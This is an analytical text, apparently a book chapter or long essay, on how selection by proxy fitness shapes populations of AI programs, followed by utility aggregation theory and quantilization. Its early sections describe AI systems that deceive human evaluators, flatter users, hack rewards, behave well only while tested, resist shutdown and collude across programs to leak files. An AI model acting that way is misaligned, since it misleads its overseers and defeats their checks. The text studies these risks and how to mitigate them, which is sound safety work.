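Harris's model of deception has the same form as the example. A program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from its capability and a contribution from its deception of human evaluators. Capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive program is just as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Harris proves that under η-locking with bounded fitness, each contribution converges to its maximum.

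Because the features vary independently and locking preserves every value that appears, the highest reachable fitness combines the best capability with the most effective deception. Mean fitness must converge to that total. If average deception kept falling short of its maximum, average capability would have to exceed its own maximum to make up the difference, which is impossible.

To follow the example over many generations, suppose the first program designs each of the 27 pairs with equal probability and every later program only copies itself.

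| Generation | Mean capability | Mean deception | Mean fitness | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 5.33 | 6.47 | −1.53 |
| 8 | 1.55 | 7.43 | 8.98 | −2.16 |
| 20 | 1.88 | 7.87 | 9.75 | −2.06 |
| 50 | 1.99 | 7.99 | 9.99 | −2.00 |

Average utility is lowest in generation 8, when many programs have a fitness of 8 or 9, and then recovers slightly to μ(10) = −2. The most useful program, with a capability of 2 and no deception, has a utility of 2, but its fitness is also only 2, so its share shrinks from the first generation onward. Someone who tracked only capability would see steady improvement throughout.

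The result depends on the maximum level of deception. If deception could reach only 2, the final program would be worth 2 − 1 = 1, compared with a starting average of 0.5. In this example, selection improves on the starting average only if the maximum is below 4.

A more pessimistic assumption than independence is that capability and deception compete for the same resources. Suppose a program with a capability of 2 can't deceive at all, one with a capability of 1 can reach a deception of 4, and one with no capability can reach 8. The program with no capability can then reach the highest fitness, 8, and the population converges to a utility of −4.

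### Whether utility depends on fitness alone

Theorem 7.1 assumes that once a program's fitness is known, its place in the tree gives no further information about its utility. The following problem with that assumption is inferred from the model and is not a result in Harris's paper.

Suppose a population has equal numbers of candid and flattering programs, all with the maximum fitness of 2. Candid programs are worth 4 and flattering ones are worth −4, so μ(2) is 0. Both kinds make locked copies with probability 0.1. Candid programs also make ordinary copies with probability 0.5, and otherwise produce failures with zero fitness. Flattering programs make ordinary copies with probability 0.8, so they produce failures less often.

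After one generation, there are two candid programs for every three flattering ones, and the average utility at a fitness of 2 has fallen to −0.8. After two generations it is about −1.38. In the long run there are two candid programs for every five flattering ones, and average utility settles at about −1.71. The example satisfies η-locking, fitness is bounded, and the population concentrates at a fitness of 2. Still, expected utility doesn't converge to 0, the value a perfect audit of the first generation would have given for μ(2).

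The curve moves even though no program in this example changes its utility or its fitness. It moves because lineages with the same present fitness differ in both utility and prospects, and selection acts on the prospects. The curve would move the other way if the more useful lineage designed better successors, and it would not move if utility were unrelated to prospects among programs of equal fitness.

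The problem is more serious if only one lineage can improve. If flattering programs can eventually design a successor with a fitness of 3 and candid ones can't, every program at the new maximum will have flattering ancestors. Audits of the original population didn't cover any program with that fitness, and extending the old curve wouldn't account for the new programs' ancestry.

An analyst can look for this by auditing programs of equal fitness from different lineages. If their average utilities differ, a single curve μ(f) isn't enough, and the analyst should estimate the relation separately for each lineage and repeat the audits as the population evolves. Harris's proof still works if the curve eventually settles to a continuous limit over the whole range. But expected utility then approaches the value of that limiting curve at f*, which early audits don't measure.

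### Objective criteria instead of human judgment

Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated assessments, such as task benchmarks, instead of human judgment. Deceiving a human evaluator then no longer increases fitness, so evolution stops specifically favoring it. He cautions that reward hacking may still raise fitness, so utility can remain well below what is possible.

In the example, selecting on a test that measured capability perfectly would drive capability to 2 and leave deception at its average of 4. Utility would converge to 2 − 2 = 0, which is better than −2 but lower than the 2 available from a capable and honest program, because ending the reward for deception doesn't remove the deception already in the population. Removing it would require a fitness function that penalizes deception, and therefore a way to detect it.

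A flawed test can lose this advantage. Suppose that programs also vary from 0 to 8 in how much they exploit flaws in the benchmark, and that each unit of exploitation reduces utility by half a unit, as deception does. Selection by benchmark then maximizes exploitation and leaves deception at its average, for a utility of 2 − 4 − 2 = −4. Selection by human judgment also gives −4, because it maximizes deception and leaves exploitation at its average. Automated criteria therefore help if exploiting them does less harm than deceiving people, or if programs have less room to exploit them than to deceive people.

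Programs that exploit a bug in a benchmark may do less harm than programs that are good at deceiving evaluators, because the auditors who estimate μ can still notice the problem. Programs that deceive evaluators may also deceive those auditors, so the population's value becomes harder to measure as it declines.

Objective tests remove the reward for persuading a human rater, but they can still reward deception by a system that recognizes when it is being tested. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests. The deception worked even though an instrument measured the emissions. Hendrycks argues that an AI agent could likewise learn to detect a test, behave well until it is released, and act differently afterward.

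Unwanted traits can also spread when the test doesn't reward them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents built on language models answered arithmetic problems in a simulated market and evolved undesirable traits that were not directly rewarded, even though arithmetic is about as objective as a criterion can be. The paper attributes this to correlated traits, which change together because they share an underlying mechanism. The experimenters set out to demonstrate this effect, so their result shows that it can occur, but not how common it is.

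The Price equation gives the size of the effect for one generation. If fitness equals capability, average deception changes by the covariance of capability and deception divided by mean capability. Under Harris's independence assumption, this change is zero. But with the variances in the example and a correlation of 0.5, one generation would raise capability by 0.67, deception by about 1.05, and utility by only about 0.14.

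### The debate over selection among AI systems

Harris's model assumes that AI systems would evolve under a fitness function that humans set. Hendrycks doubts that humans will keep that control. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, and Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favor systems that deceive, gain power and resist being switched off. He calls such systems selfish because of what they do, without assuming selfish intent. One of his examples is that a product can spread as well by merely appearing useful as by being useful.

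Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this prediction. Dog breeding also meets them, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders decided which dogs reproduced. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems domesticated in this sense, since people decide which systems to develop and release. They think selfishness typically results from blind selection, in which no one chooses. They add that competition made aviation safer because passengers and regulators demanded safety.

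On deception, they argue that a system would hide its motives only if it already had selfish ones, so the argument may be circular. They also doubt that deception could build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Harris's result weakens the first point because it requires only that programs differ in how they influence evaluators and that this influence increases their fitness, not that programs have motives. The second point identifies a limit of the model, which keeps the fitness function fixed. Designers could change the function, but only if they detected the deception.

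Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, and they mention crops, such as varieties of potato, that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. They use breeders' ignorance of genetics to argue that opacity doesn't make selection blind in the way that favors selfishness. But the potatoes also illustrate why utility is hard to estimate, because breeders who had full control over reproduction still got harmful traits they couldn't see.

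*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them about dominance but predicts that selection for usefulness will produce sycophancy, in which a system flatters its users and confirms their unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, but both describe a way for approval to rise faster than real usefulness, which is enough to lower μ at high fitness.

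Boudry and Friederich also agree that AI systems that reproduced without human control and competed for resources over many generations could become a grave danger. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates breeder scenarios with domestication and ecosystem scenarios with blind selection.

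Human support could still influence which systems spread in an open environment. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), behavior that benefits humans slows an AI system's immediate reproduction but can strengthen humans' ability to support AI systems. Selection can then favor a mix of aligned and self-directed behavior, because the mix grows faster in the long run than either alone.

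According to a statement from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller and colleagues recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under complete, centralized human control. Humans would then choose the fitness function, but they might choose a poor one. In the example with 27 pairs, humans allot all the resources, and average utility still falls from −1 to −2.

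## Adding up value over many components

Harris's result about utility depends on adding up a separate value for each program in a population. Anyone who values a portfolio of charities, a fleet of machines or a group of people from scores for its members does the same thing. Adding is convenient because the average of a sum is easy to calculate, even when the members depend on one another. But the value of a collection may not equal the sum of its members' values.

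### The expected value of a sum

For any components with true values U₁ to Uₙ,

E[U₁ + … + Uₙ] = E[U₁] + … + E[Uₙ].

If the total value of 1,000 programs is the sum of their individual values, an analyst can estimate it by finding the expected value of each program and adding the results. This works even if the programs' values rise and fall together. In a table with a row for each equally likely outcome and a column for each program, the average of the row totals equals the sum of the column averages, because both equal the grand total divided by the number of rows.

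Dependence between components changes the spread of their total but not its mean. If 100 components each have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the total has a mean of 500. Its standard deviation is 100 if the components are independent and 1,000 if they are perfectly correlated. Someone whose utility equals the total can ignore this difference.

The expected value of each component has to take account of all the readings, not just its own. Suppose again that systems come in families, with half of the variance of true values between families and half within them. Ten systems from one family have readings that average 70. Correcting each reading separately, with a population mean of 50 and a weight of 0.5, gives an average estimate of 60 and a total of 600. But ten high readings from one family are evidence that the family is good. Including that evidence raises the average estimate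 to 66.9 and the total to 669.

Each component's mean must also be finite. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives an example with two components. With probability 1/2 they are worth 2 and −2, with probability 1/4 they are worth 4 and −4, with probability 1/8 they are worth 8 and −8, and so on. The total is always 0, but the first component has a mean of infinity and the second has a mean of minus infinity, so the sum of the two means is undefined.

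### Average or total

Harris's share-weighted sum is an average, because the shares add up to 1. For a fixed number of programs, the total is that number times the average, so the two measures rank populations the same way.

Total and average value can move in opposite directions when the number of programs changes. Adding 1,000 programs worth 3 each to 1,000 worth 5 each raises the total from 5,000 to 8,000 but lowers the average from 5 to 4. Harris's model includes only shares, so it can't show whether the expansion is an improvement.

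An average also dilutes disasters, because a loss caused by one of N equally common programs counts for only 1/N of its size. Suppose every program is normally worth 1, but a single bad program can destroy everything the others achieve, so that the population's value falls from 1 to 0. The average falls to 0 only if the bad program is assigned a value of −(N − 1). That is −999 among 1,000 programs and −999,999 among a million, so no fixed value works for every population size. With two bad programs, the average would fall to −1, even though the second has nothing left to destroy.

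Harris avoids this dilution by giving a catastrophic program a utility of minus infinity, but that makes it impossible to compare risks. A policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such a program and a policy with a 50% chance both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

There are also general objections to unbounded utility functions. Neth mentions that they cause problems for decisions under uncertainty, and Fishburn shows that the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility imply bounded utilities.

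A more direct approach is to subtract a finite loss L if at least one disaster happens. The expected value of the population is then

(average of μ) − L × Pr(at least one disaster).

This formula gives sensible comparisons at every population size, but it is no longer a sum over programs. The probability of at least one disaster depends on whether the programs tend to fail separately or together.

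### A test for choices under risk

For choices under risk, Fishburn gives an exact condition, called additive independence, for utility to be a sum over components. Two gambles must be equally good whenever each component has the same probability distribution in both, however the gambles combine the components.

Two gambles on a fair coin can test whether a decision-maker's utility is a sum over two components. The first gives (good, good) on heads and (bad, bad) on tails, and the second gives (good, bad) on heads and (bad, good) on tails. Each component has an even chance of being good in either gamble, so if the decision-maker prefers one gamble to the other, their utility is not a sum over the components.

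To see why passing the test is sufficient, let x and y be the states of the two components, and choose a reference state for each, x₀ and y₀.

1. A coin flip between (x, y) and (x₀, y₀) gives each component the same chances as a coin flip between (x, y₀) and (x₀, y).
2. If the two gambles are equally good, then u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y).
3. Therefore u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)]. The first term depends only on x and the bracket depends only on y.

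The argument extends to more components by adding them one at a time. The reference states can stay the same throughout, which reduces the number of comparisons. One of Fishburn's exercises, about the cost and completion time of a bridge, uses the same reference cost and time in every test gamble.

Fishburn doubts that people would always pass the test. He compares two incomes, each spread over two years. The first has an even chance of being low in both years or high in both. The second is certain to be low in one year and high in the other. He suspects many people would prefer the second. He finds the condition more plausible when the components are different kinds of things.

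He had introduced this approach in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), where he observed that many procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly. For instance, scoring candidates by adding points for experience, references and test results means assuming that good references add as much to an experienced candidate's value as to a novice's.

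The coin-flip test assumes that every combination of states is possible. If some combinations are impossible, for example because two programs can't run at the same time, passing the test may not be enough. The decision-maker must then be indifferent between any two gambles that give each component the same chances of being in each state, not just between coin flips.

Additive independence is easy to confuse with the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which Fishburn and Wakker call the most central idea in risk theory since the mid-twentieth century. Under that axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when each is mixed with a third gamble in the same proportion. Every expected-utility maximizer satisfies the axiom, including those whose utility is not a sum over components.

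### A weaker condition for certain outcomes

When no risk is involved, a sum of component values only needs to rank outcomes correctly. Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959) developed the standard conditions for such a sum to exist. The main condition, separability, is that the choice between two outcomes must not depend on the state of any components they share. For example, a preference for program A over program B must hold whichever other programs are running.

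In Fishburn's presentation of the theorem, separability guarantees that some function of the form v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ranks all outcomes correctly, provided that at least three components matter, preferences are consistent and continuous, and each component can vary continuously.

With only two components, writing value as a sum requires a stronger condition than separability, because any value that rises with both is separable. Suppose value is x + y + min(x, y). Then (0, 3) and (1, 1) are both worth 3, and (1, 5) and (2, 3) are both worth 7. If some sum v₁(x) + v₂(y) gave the same ranking, adding these two equalities and canceling terms would make (0, 5) and (2, 1) equally good. But they are worth 5 and 4, so no sum can reproduce the ranking.

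Debreu's condition is not enough to justify adding expected values. Suppose the value of a collection is x × y, with x and y both positive. This value is separable, and log x + log y ranks all outcomes correctly when they are certain. But a coin flip between (10, 10) and (1, 1) has an expected value of 50.5, while a coin flip between (10, 1) and (1, 10) has an expected value of 10. An analyst who added expected logarithms would rate the two as equal. A sum that ranks certain outcomes correctly can therefore badly misrank gambles, and an opaque system always involves risk.

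### Sums over people

By the 1950s many economists had given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of people's utilities. As John Harsanyi recounts in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), critics had rejected the intuitive measurement and comparison of utilities, and Abram Bergson had proposed using any function that fitted one's ethical judgments. Harsanyi proved that social utility must nevertheless be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, if each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is.

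1. If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent, so society is too. Social expected utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities.
2. Mixing two gambles mixes each person's expected utilities in the same proportion, and it does the same to society's.
3. A function that always turns a mixture of lists into the same mixture of social values is a constant plus a weighted sum.

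If society also prefers any gamble that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, all the weights are positive.

The theorem is closely related to Fishburn's test. A coin flip between (good, good) and (bad, bad) gives each person the same chances as a coin flip between (good, bad) and (bad, good). People who care only about their own result are indifferent between the two gambles, so society must be too.

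Harsanyi's assumptions don't determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 doesn't change that person's choices, so we can't tell from choices alone how much the person should count. Neth notes that a utility function over several people's well-being presupposes a way to compare their well-being. Amartya Sen also objected that a utility function derived from choices among gambles need not measure well-being at all.

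In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the theorem ignores fairness. Suppose two equally needy patients could benefit from a treatment, but there is only one dose. Giving it to the first patient produces the same total benefit as flipping a coin to decide who gets it. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives both patients a chance. But an expected-utility maximizer who considers the two outcomes equally good can't prefer the coin flip, because its expected utility is the average of two equal numbers. Diamond therefore rejected the assumption that society's preferences should satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

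One reply is that the coin flip leads to different outcomes. Unlike a patient who is unlucky in a fair draw, a patient whom the doctors passed over has a complaint against them. If fair treatment is worth 0.05 to each patient, the coin flip has the highest total, 1.1. This reply saves the theorem, but it makes the value of the outcome for one patient depend on what could have happened to the other. An analyst can therefore no longer find that value by looking at how each patient ends up.

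Harsanyi's argument applies to groups whose members have their own preferences, and it requires the group to be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It therefore doesn't justify adding value over programs or machine parts. A program's utility, in Harris's sense, is its value to humans, and whether such values add up depends on how the programs work together.

### Systems that fail if any part fails

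If a system has 1,000 parts and each has a 0.001 chance of failing in a given week, the expected number of working parts is 999, however the failures are related. But if the system works only when every part works, its chance of working can be anywhere from 0 to 0.999, depending on whether parts tend to fail together.

| How the parts fail | Expected working parts | Chance that all work | Chance that at least one works |
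|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 999 | 0.37 | almost 1 |
| All together or not at all | 999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Exactly one fails each week | 999 | 0 | 1 |

If the parts are independent, the chance that they all survive is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If they always fail together, it is 0.999. If exactly one part, chosen at random, fails each week, each part still fails with probability 0.001, but the system never works. If a working system is worth 100, its expected value is about 37 in the first case, 99.9 in the second and 0 in the third. Correcting the scores of individual parts cannot distinguish these cases, because each part has the same expected value in all three.

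The chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the individual failure chances and at least the largest of them, however the failures depend on one another. For ten parts that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, these limits are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so the system works with a probability between 0.99 and 0.999. An analyst who adds the failure chances will therefore be slightly pessimistic at worst. For 1,000 such parts, the limits are 100 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which are too far apart to be useful.

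Repeated selection can make shared failures more likely. In Harris's model, if the limits that define lineage exponents exist and one program in a generation has the highest exponent, nearly the whole population eventually descends from that program. Programs with a common ancestor may well share its flaws. An analyst who treats a million such programs as independent will underestimate the chance that they all fail at once.

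### Backups and complements

When parts serve as backups for one another, only the best result counts. Suppose two programs each have a 0.9 chance of solving a problem, and a solution is worth 10. Their separate values add up to 18, but the pair can't be worth more than 10. If they fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability 0.99, so the pair is worth 9.9. If they always fail on the same problems, the pair is worth 9, and the second program adds nothing.

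When components serve as backups for each other, choosing the ones with the highest individual expected values can be a mistake. Suppose a decision-maker can buy two programs, try both and keep the better one. Programs A and B are each certain to be worth 6. Program C is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, for an average of 5. A and B together give 6. A and C give 10 half of the time and 6 otherwise, an average of 8. A and C are the better pair, even though their expected values add up to 11 rather than 12, because the decision-maker benefits when C succeeds and can use A when C fails.

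Noise in the scores has the same effect. In the running example, systems with a reading of 80 have an expected true value of 65, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If a decision-maker can try ten such systems and keep the best, the expected value of the one kept is 65 + 1.54 × 7.1, or about 76, if the remaining uncertainties are independent. If the ten systems are copies of one another, the expected value is still 65.

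Complements are components that are more valuable together. Suppose that a program that writes code and a program that checks it are together worth 10 if both are good, and nothing otherwise. Each has an even chance of being good. If their qualities are independent, the pair is worth 2.5 on average. If good writers always come with good checkers, it is worth 5, and if they never do, it is worth 0. The general rule for a product is

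E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

so an analyst needs the covariance as well as the two means.

The coin-flip test shows how the components interact. People who want complements prefer the gamble between (good, good) and (bad, bad), because a single good component does little for them. If they want backups instead, they prefer the gamble between (good, bad) and (bad, good), because it always gives them one component that works.

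### Diminishing returns

The value per unit may also fall as the total grows. Suppose that 100 programs each produce either 0 or 2 units of output with equal probability, and that a total output of S is worth √S. The expected output is 100 units whether or not the programs are independent. If they are independent, output is usually close to 100 and the expected value of √S is about 9.99. If they all succeed or fail together, output is either 0 or 200 and the expected value of √S is about 7.07.

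This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For a function g that rises ever more slowly, E[g(S)] is never greater than g(E[S]). The reason is that a straight line touching the curve at the average, m, lies on or above the curve everywhere, so

g(S) ≤ g(m) + (slope at m) × (S − m).

Averaging removes the last term, because the average of S − m is zero. The inequality reverses for a function that rises more and more steeply. The gap depends on how much S varies, which is why shared failures reduce value much more than independent ones.

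Values can still be added when each component has diminishing returns. If each program's value is √X, where X is its own output, the total value is the sum of those square roots. When output is uncertain, the analyst must average √X rather than take the square root of the average output. For a program equally likely to produce 0 or 100, the expected value is 5, while the square root of the average output is 7.07.

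### Programs that communicate

Harris acknowledges that the utility of many programs running at once could reflect "a complicated interaction of their individual programs". Communication between programs, which his model leaves out, can make a program's value depend on which others are running. For instance, one program may have access to confidential files but no internet connection, while another has a connection but no access to the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can if the first sends the files to the second.

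The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of programs. N programs form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten programs and 499,500 for 1,000. If each pair had a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful interaction, a trial with ten programs would have less than a one-in-2,000 chance of including any harmful pair, while a population of 1,000 would have about five on average. Neither audits of single programs nor a successful small trial would reveal the problem.

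### Alternatives to a simple sum

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 book on decisions with several objectives, popularized a form with only one extra constant. Let uᵢ be the utility of component i on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let U be the utility of the collection on the same scale. Then

1 + KU = (1 + Ka₁u₁)(1 + Ka₂u₂) … (1 + Kaₙuₙ).

The weight aᵢ is the utility of having component i at its best and all the others at their worst. The constant K follows from the weights, because U must equal 1 when every component is at its best. If the weights add up to 1, K is zero and the formula becomes a weighted sum.

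If two components each have a weight of 0.3, K is about 4.4. They are complements, because having both in their best state is worth 1, while having only one in its best state is worth 0.3. With weights of 0.7, K is about −0.8 and the components can partly replace each other. With weights of 1, K is −1 and the components are perfect backups, because either one alone is enough.

This form requires only that preferences among gambles on any group of components do not depend on the fixed states of the others, which is a weaker condition than additive independence. If the components are statistically independent, the analyst still needs only the expected utility of each one, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Otherwise, the analyst also needs their joint distribution. The main limitation is that a single K governs every interaction, so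 the formula can't describe a collection in which some pairs are complements and others are backups.

Pairwise terms allow for such differences. The analyst adds a value for each component and a correction for each pair, but 1,000 components have 499,500 pairs. If the components form a chain and each interacts only with its neighbors, the analyst has to assess only 999 pairs. If the components instead fall into ten types and each correction depends only on the pair's types, there are 55 corrections, including those for two components of the same type.

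Fishburn proves that a sum over overlapping groups, such as pairs, is valid exactly when any two gambles that give every group the same chances are equally good. Harm that requires three programs at once violates this condition for pairs. Suppose one gamble has a one-quarter chance of running no programs and a one-quarter chance of running each of the three possible pairs. Another has a one-quarter chance of running all three programs and a one-quarter chance of running each program alone. Every pair has the same chances in both gambles: both run a quarter of the time, neither runs a quarter of the time, and each runs without the other a quarter of the time. But the first gamble never causes the harm, while the second causes it a quarter of the time. Adding a term for every group of three among 1,000 components would take more than 166 million terms.

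When the main concern is shared failure, a joint failure model may be enough. In the system of 1,000 parts, suppose half of each part's failure chance comes from a common cause that disables every part, and the other half from independent faults. The common cause does not occur with probability 0.9995, and all the parts avoid independent faults with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.61. The system works with probability 0.61, compared with 0.37 if the failures were all independent. The model needs only one more number, the share of each part's failure chance due to the common cause.

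The rate of common-cause faults is hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that independent faults occur in fewer than 0.05 per cent of trials, an analyst needs about 6,000 trials without a fault, and six weeks of watching 1,000 parts provides them. A common cause affects all the parts at once, so each week counts as a single trial, and showing that common causes are equally rare would take about 6,000 weeks, or 115 years. In practice, the analyst has to combine data from many similar systems or look for possible common causes in the design, such as a shared power supply or shared code.

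The last option is to measure each collection as one system. The analyst gives the collection a score and audits its true value, so μ(p) becomes the expected value of collections with that score. This captures every interaction that occurs in the audited collections, including ones nobody thought of. But auditing 1,000 programs in groups of ten yields only 100 data points. It also doesn't show which member caused a bad result, and results for groups of ten may not hold for groups of 1,000.

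### Deciding whether a sum is good enough

A sum can be accurate enough even if it isn't exactly right. For two components that each either work or fail, define the interaction as

D = u(both work) + u(both fail) − u(only the first works) − u(only the second works).

D is zero when the pair passes the coin-flip test. Suppose the analyst starts from the pair's value when both components work and subtracts the loss from each failure separately. This estimate is correct unless both components fail, so the expected true value minus the estimate is D × Pr(both fail). The probability that both fail can't exceed the smaller of the two individual failure probabilities, which limits the error even when the analyst doesn't know how the failures depend on each other.

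If two backups each fail with probability 0.1 and a solution is worth 10, then D is 10 + 0 − 10 − 10 = −10. Neither failure causes a loss by itself, so the sum gives the pair a value of 10. The pair's true value is 9.9 if the failures are independent and 9 if they always happen together.

An analyst can use this result in the following procedure:

1. Define the value of the whole collection. Decide whether the total or the average matters if the number of components changes, and treat any disaster that a single component can cause as a separate loss to the whole.
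2. Estimate each component's expected value from all the scores, including what they reveal about shared origins.
3. Apply the coin-flip test to the pairs and groups most likely to interact, such as backups, components that exchange information and components with a common supplier or ancestor. The same test applies to separate features of a single outcome.
4. Where the test fails, estimate D and multiply it by the highest plausible chance of a joint failure. Add up these errors over all the interacting pairs, because many small ones can matter. Treat harms that need three or more components separately.
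5. Compare the possible error with the margin of the decision. If the sum values a collection at 99 and the alternative is worth 90, an error of 1 changes nothing. If the alternative is worth 98.5, the same error could reverse the choice.
6. If the error is too large, model the interaction responsible for most of it. A single common cause calls for a joint failure model, and a few strong interactions call for pairwise terms. If the interactions are numerous or unknown, measure whole collections.
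7. Before relying on the result, audit some complete collections of the size that the decision-maker will use, and compare their true values with the predictions. If only smaller collections are available, audit several sizes and check whether the prediction error grows with the number of components.

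## Deciding how hard to select

A decision-maker who knows the whole curve μ(p) should pick the candidate whose score has the highest μ, even if another candidate scored higher. In the example where one test in 100 is faulty, μ peaks at 1.90 for a score near 4.3, so a candidate that scored 4.3 is a better choice than one that scored 6. If the alternative is a system known to be worth 1, the decision-maker should accept scores between about 2.0 and 5.4 and reject any higher score that is at all likely to occur.

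In that example, someone who can set only a minimum score should put it near 3, which gives accepted systems an average value of 1.45. Adding a maximum score of 5 raises the average to 1.67.

Testing more candidates takes resources, even when μ keeps rising. In the running example, where true values have a mean of 50 and both values and errors have standard deviations of 10, testing a ninth candidate raises the winner's expected value by 0.43 points and testing a tenth raises it by 0.38. If the resources used in each test are worth 0.4 points, the best number to test is nine.

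Usually, audits cover only the middle of the range and nobody knows where μ peaks. In that case, the decision-maker can choose at random among the better options in a trusted set, penalize departures from ordinary behavior, stop when true value seems to fall, or limit the optimizer's capability.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people ordinarily take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its frequency.

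Taylor's guarantee concerns hidden cost, C, the amount by which the proxy overstates an action's true value. In her original setting, she assumes that C is never negative. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer.

1. The quantilizer drops the actions below the cutoff and multiplies the probabilities of those above it by 1/q. An action that straddles the cutoff gets a smaller increase. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
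2. The expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a) × C(a) over all actions. Since C(a) is never negative, this is at most the sum of D(a) × C(a)/q.
3. That last sum is the ordinary average cost divided by q.

If q is 0.01 and ordinary actions have an average hidden harm of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. For example, if ordinary behavior causes some disaster one time in 1,000, the quantilizer causes it at most one time in ten. It reaches that limit only if every action that causes the disaster is in the top 1 per cent.

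The bound helps us choose q. Suppose ordinary proxy scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the only hidden harm is a disaster that reduces the value by 10 and ordinarily happens 1 time in 1,000.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible chance of disaster | Guaranteed expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% | 1.65 |
| 0.027 | 2.31 | 3.7% | 1.94 |
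| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% | −6.63 |

The guaranteed value is highest when q is about 0.027. Stricter selection still raises the proxy, but the possible cost rises faster.

Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy when all we know about the cost is its average under a base policy. As *Explained simply quantilizers* states, no other strategy then gets a higher proxy score for the same limit on worst-case expected cost. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability the strategy has multiplied by the largest factor. Limiting the worst case to 1/q times the base policy's average cost therefore means that no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score under that cap by raising the top-scoring actions to the cap until they use up all the probability.

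The guarantee requires a reason to believe that ordinary actions do little hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* suggests one for human demonstrations: teachers may forget to mention some failures when they state a goal, but they will probably not omit the mistakes they often make themselves.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that Taylor's bound also requires a limit on how far the proxy can understate true value. If the proxy can understate it by up to c, the possible loss grows by c(1 − q)/q, so with q = 0.01 even a c of 0.01 adds 0.99. If c has no limit, there is no guarantee. For example, the proxy could overstate the top 1 per cent of actions by 1,000 and understate the rest by about 10.1. These errors would average zero over the trusted distribution, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick an action overstated by 1,000 every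 time. Ordinary measurement noise can lower a score as well as raise it, so the bound doesn't cover it unless the noise has a known limit.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with misleading proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true score depended on how far it traveled and how long it stayed up. Programs trained to maximize the proxy had poor true scores in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain part of the gap. The results support quantilization over unlimited maximization, but they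 give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes six choices in a row, it can make a particular sequence up to 10⁶ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A disaster that requires six unusual steps may go from negligible to likely. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this multiplication, but requires a trusted distribution of plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for Markov decision processes, where each action affects the situation the next action is taken in. It gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time, so computing it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

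### A penalty on divergence

Developers of language models often train them to maximize a proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from a base model:

average proxy reward − β × KL.

A policy gives the probability of each possible response. KL is the divergence of the new policy from the base policy, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(P/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

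In the running example, β = 10 raises the average reading from 50 to 70 and the average true value from 50 to 60, at a divergence of 1. Halving β to 5 raises the average reading to 90 and the average true value to 70, at a divergence of 4. The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two in both cases, but weakening the penalty always raises the average true value.

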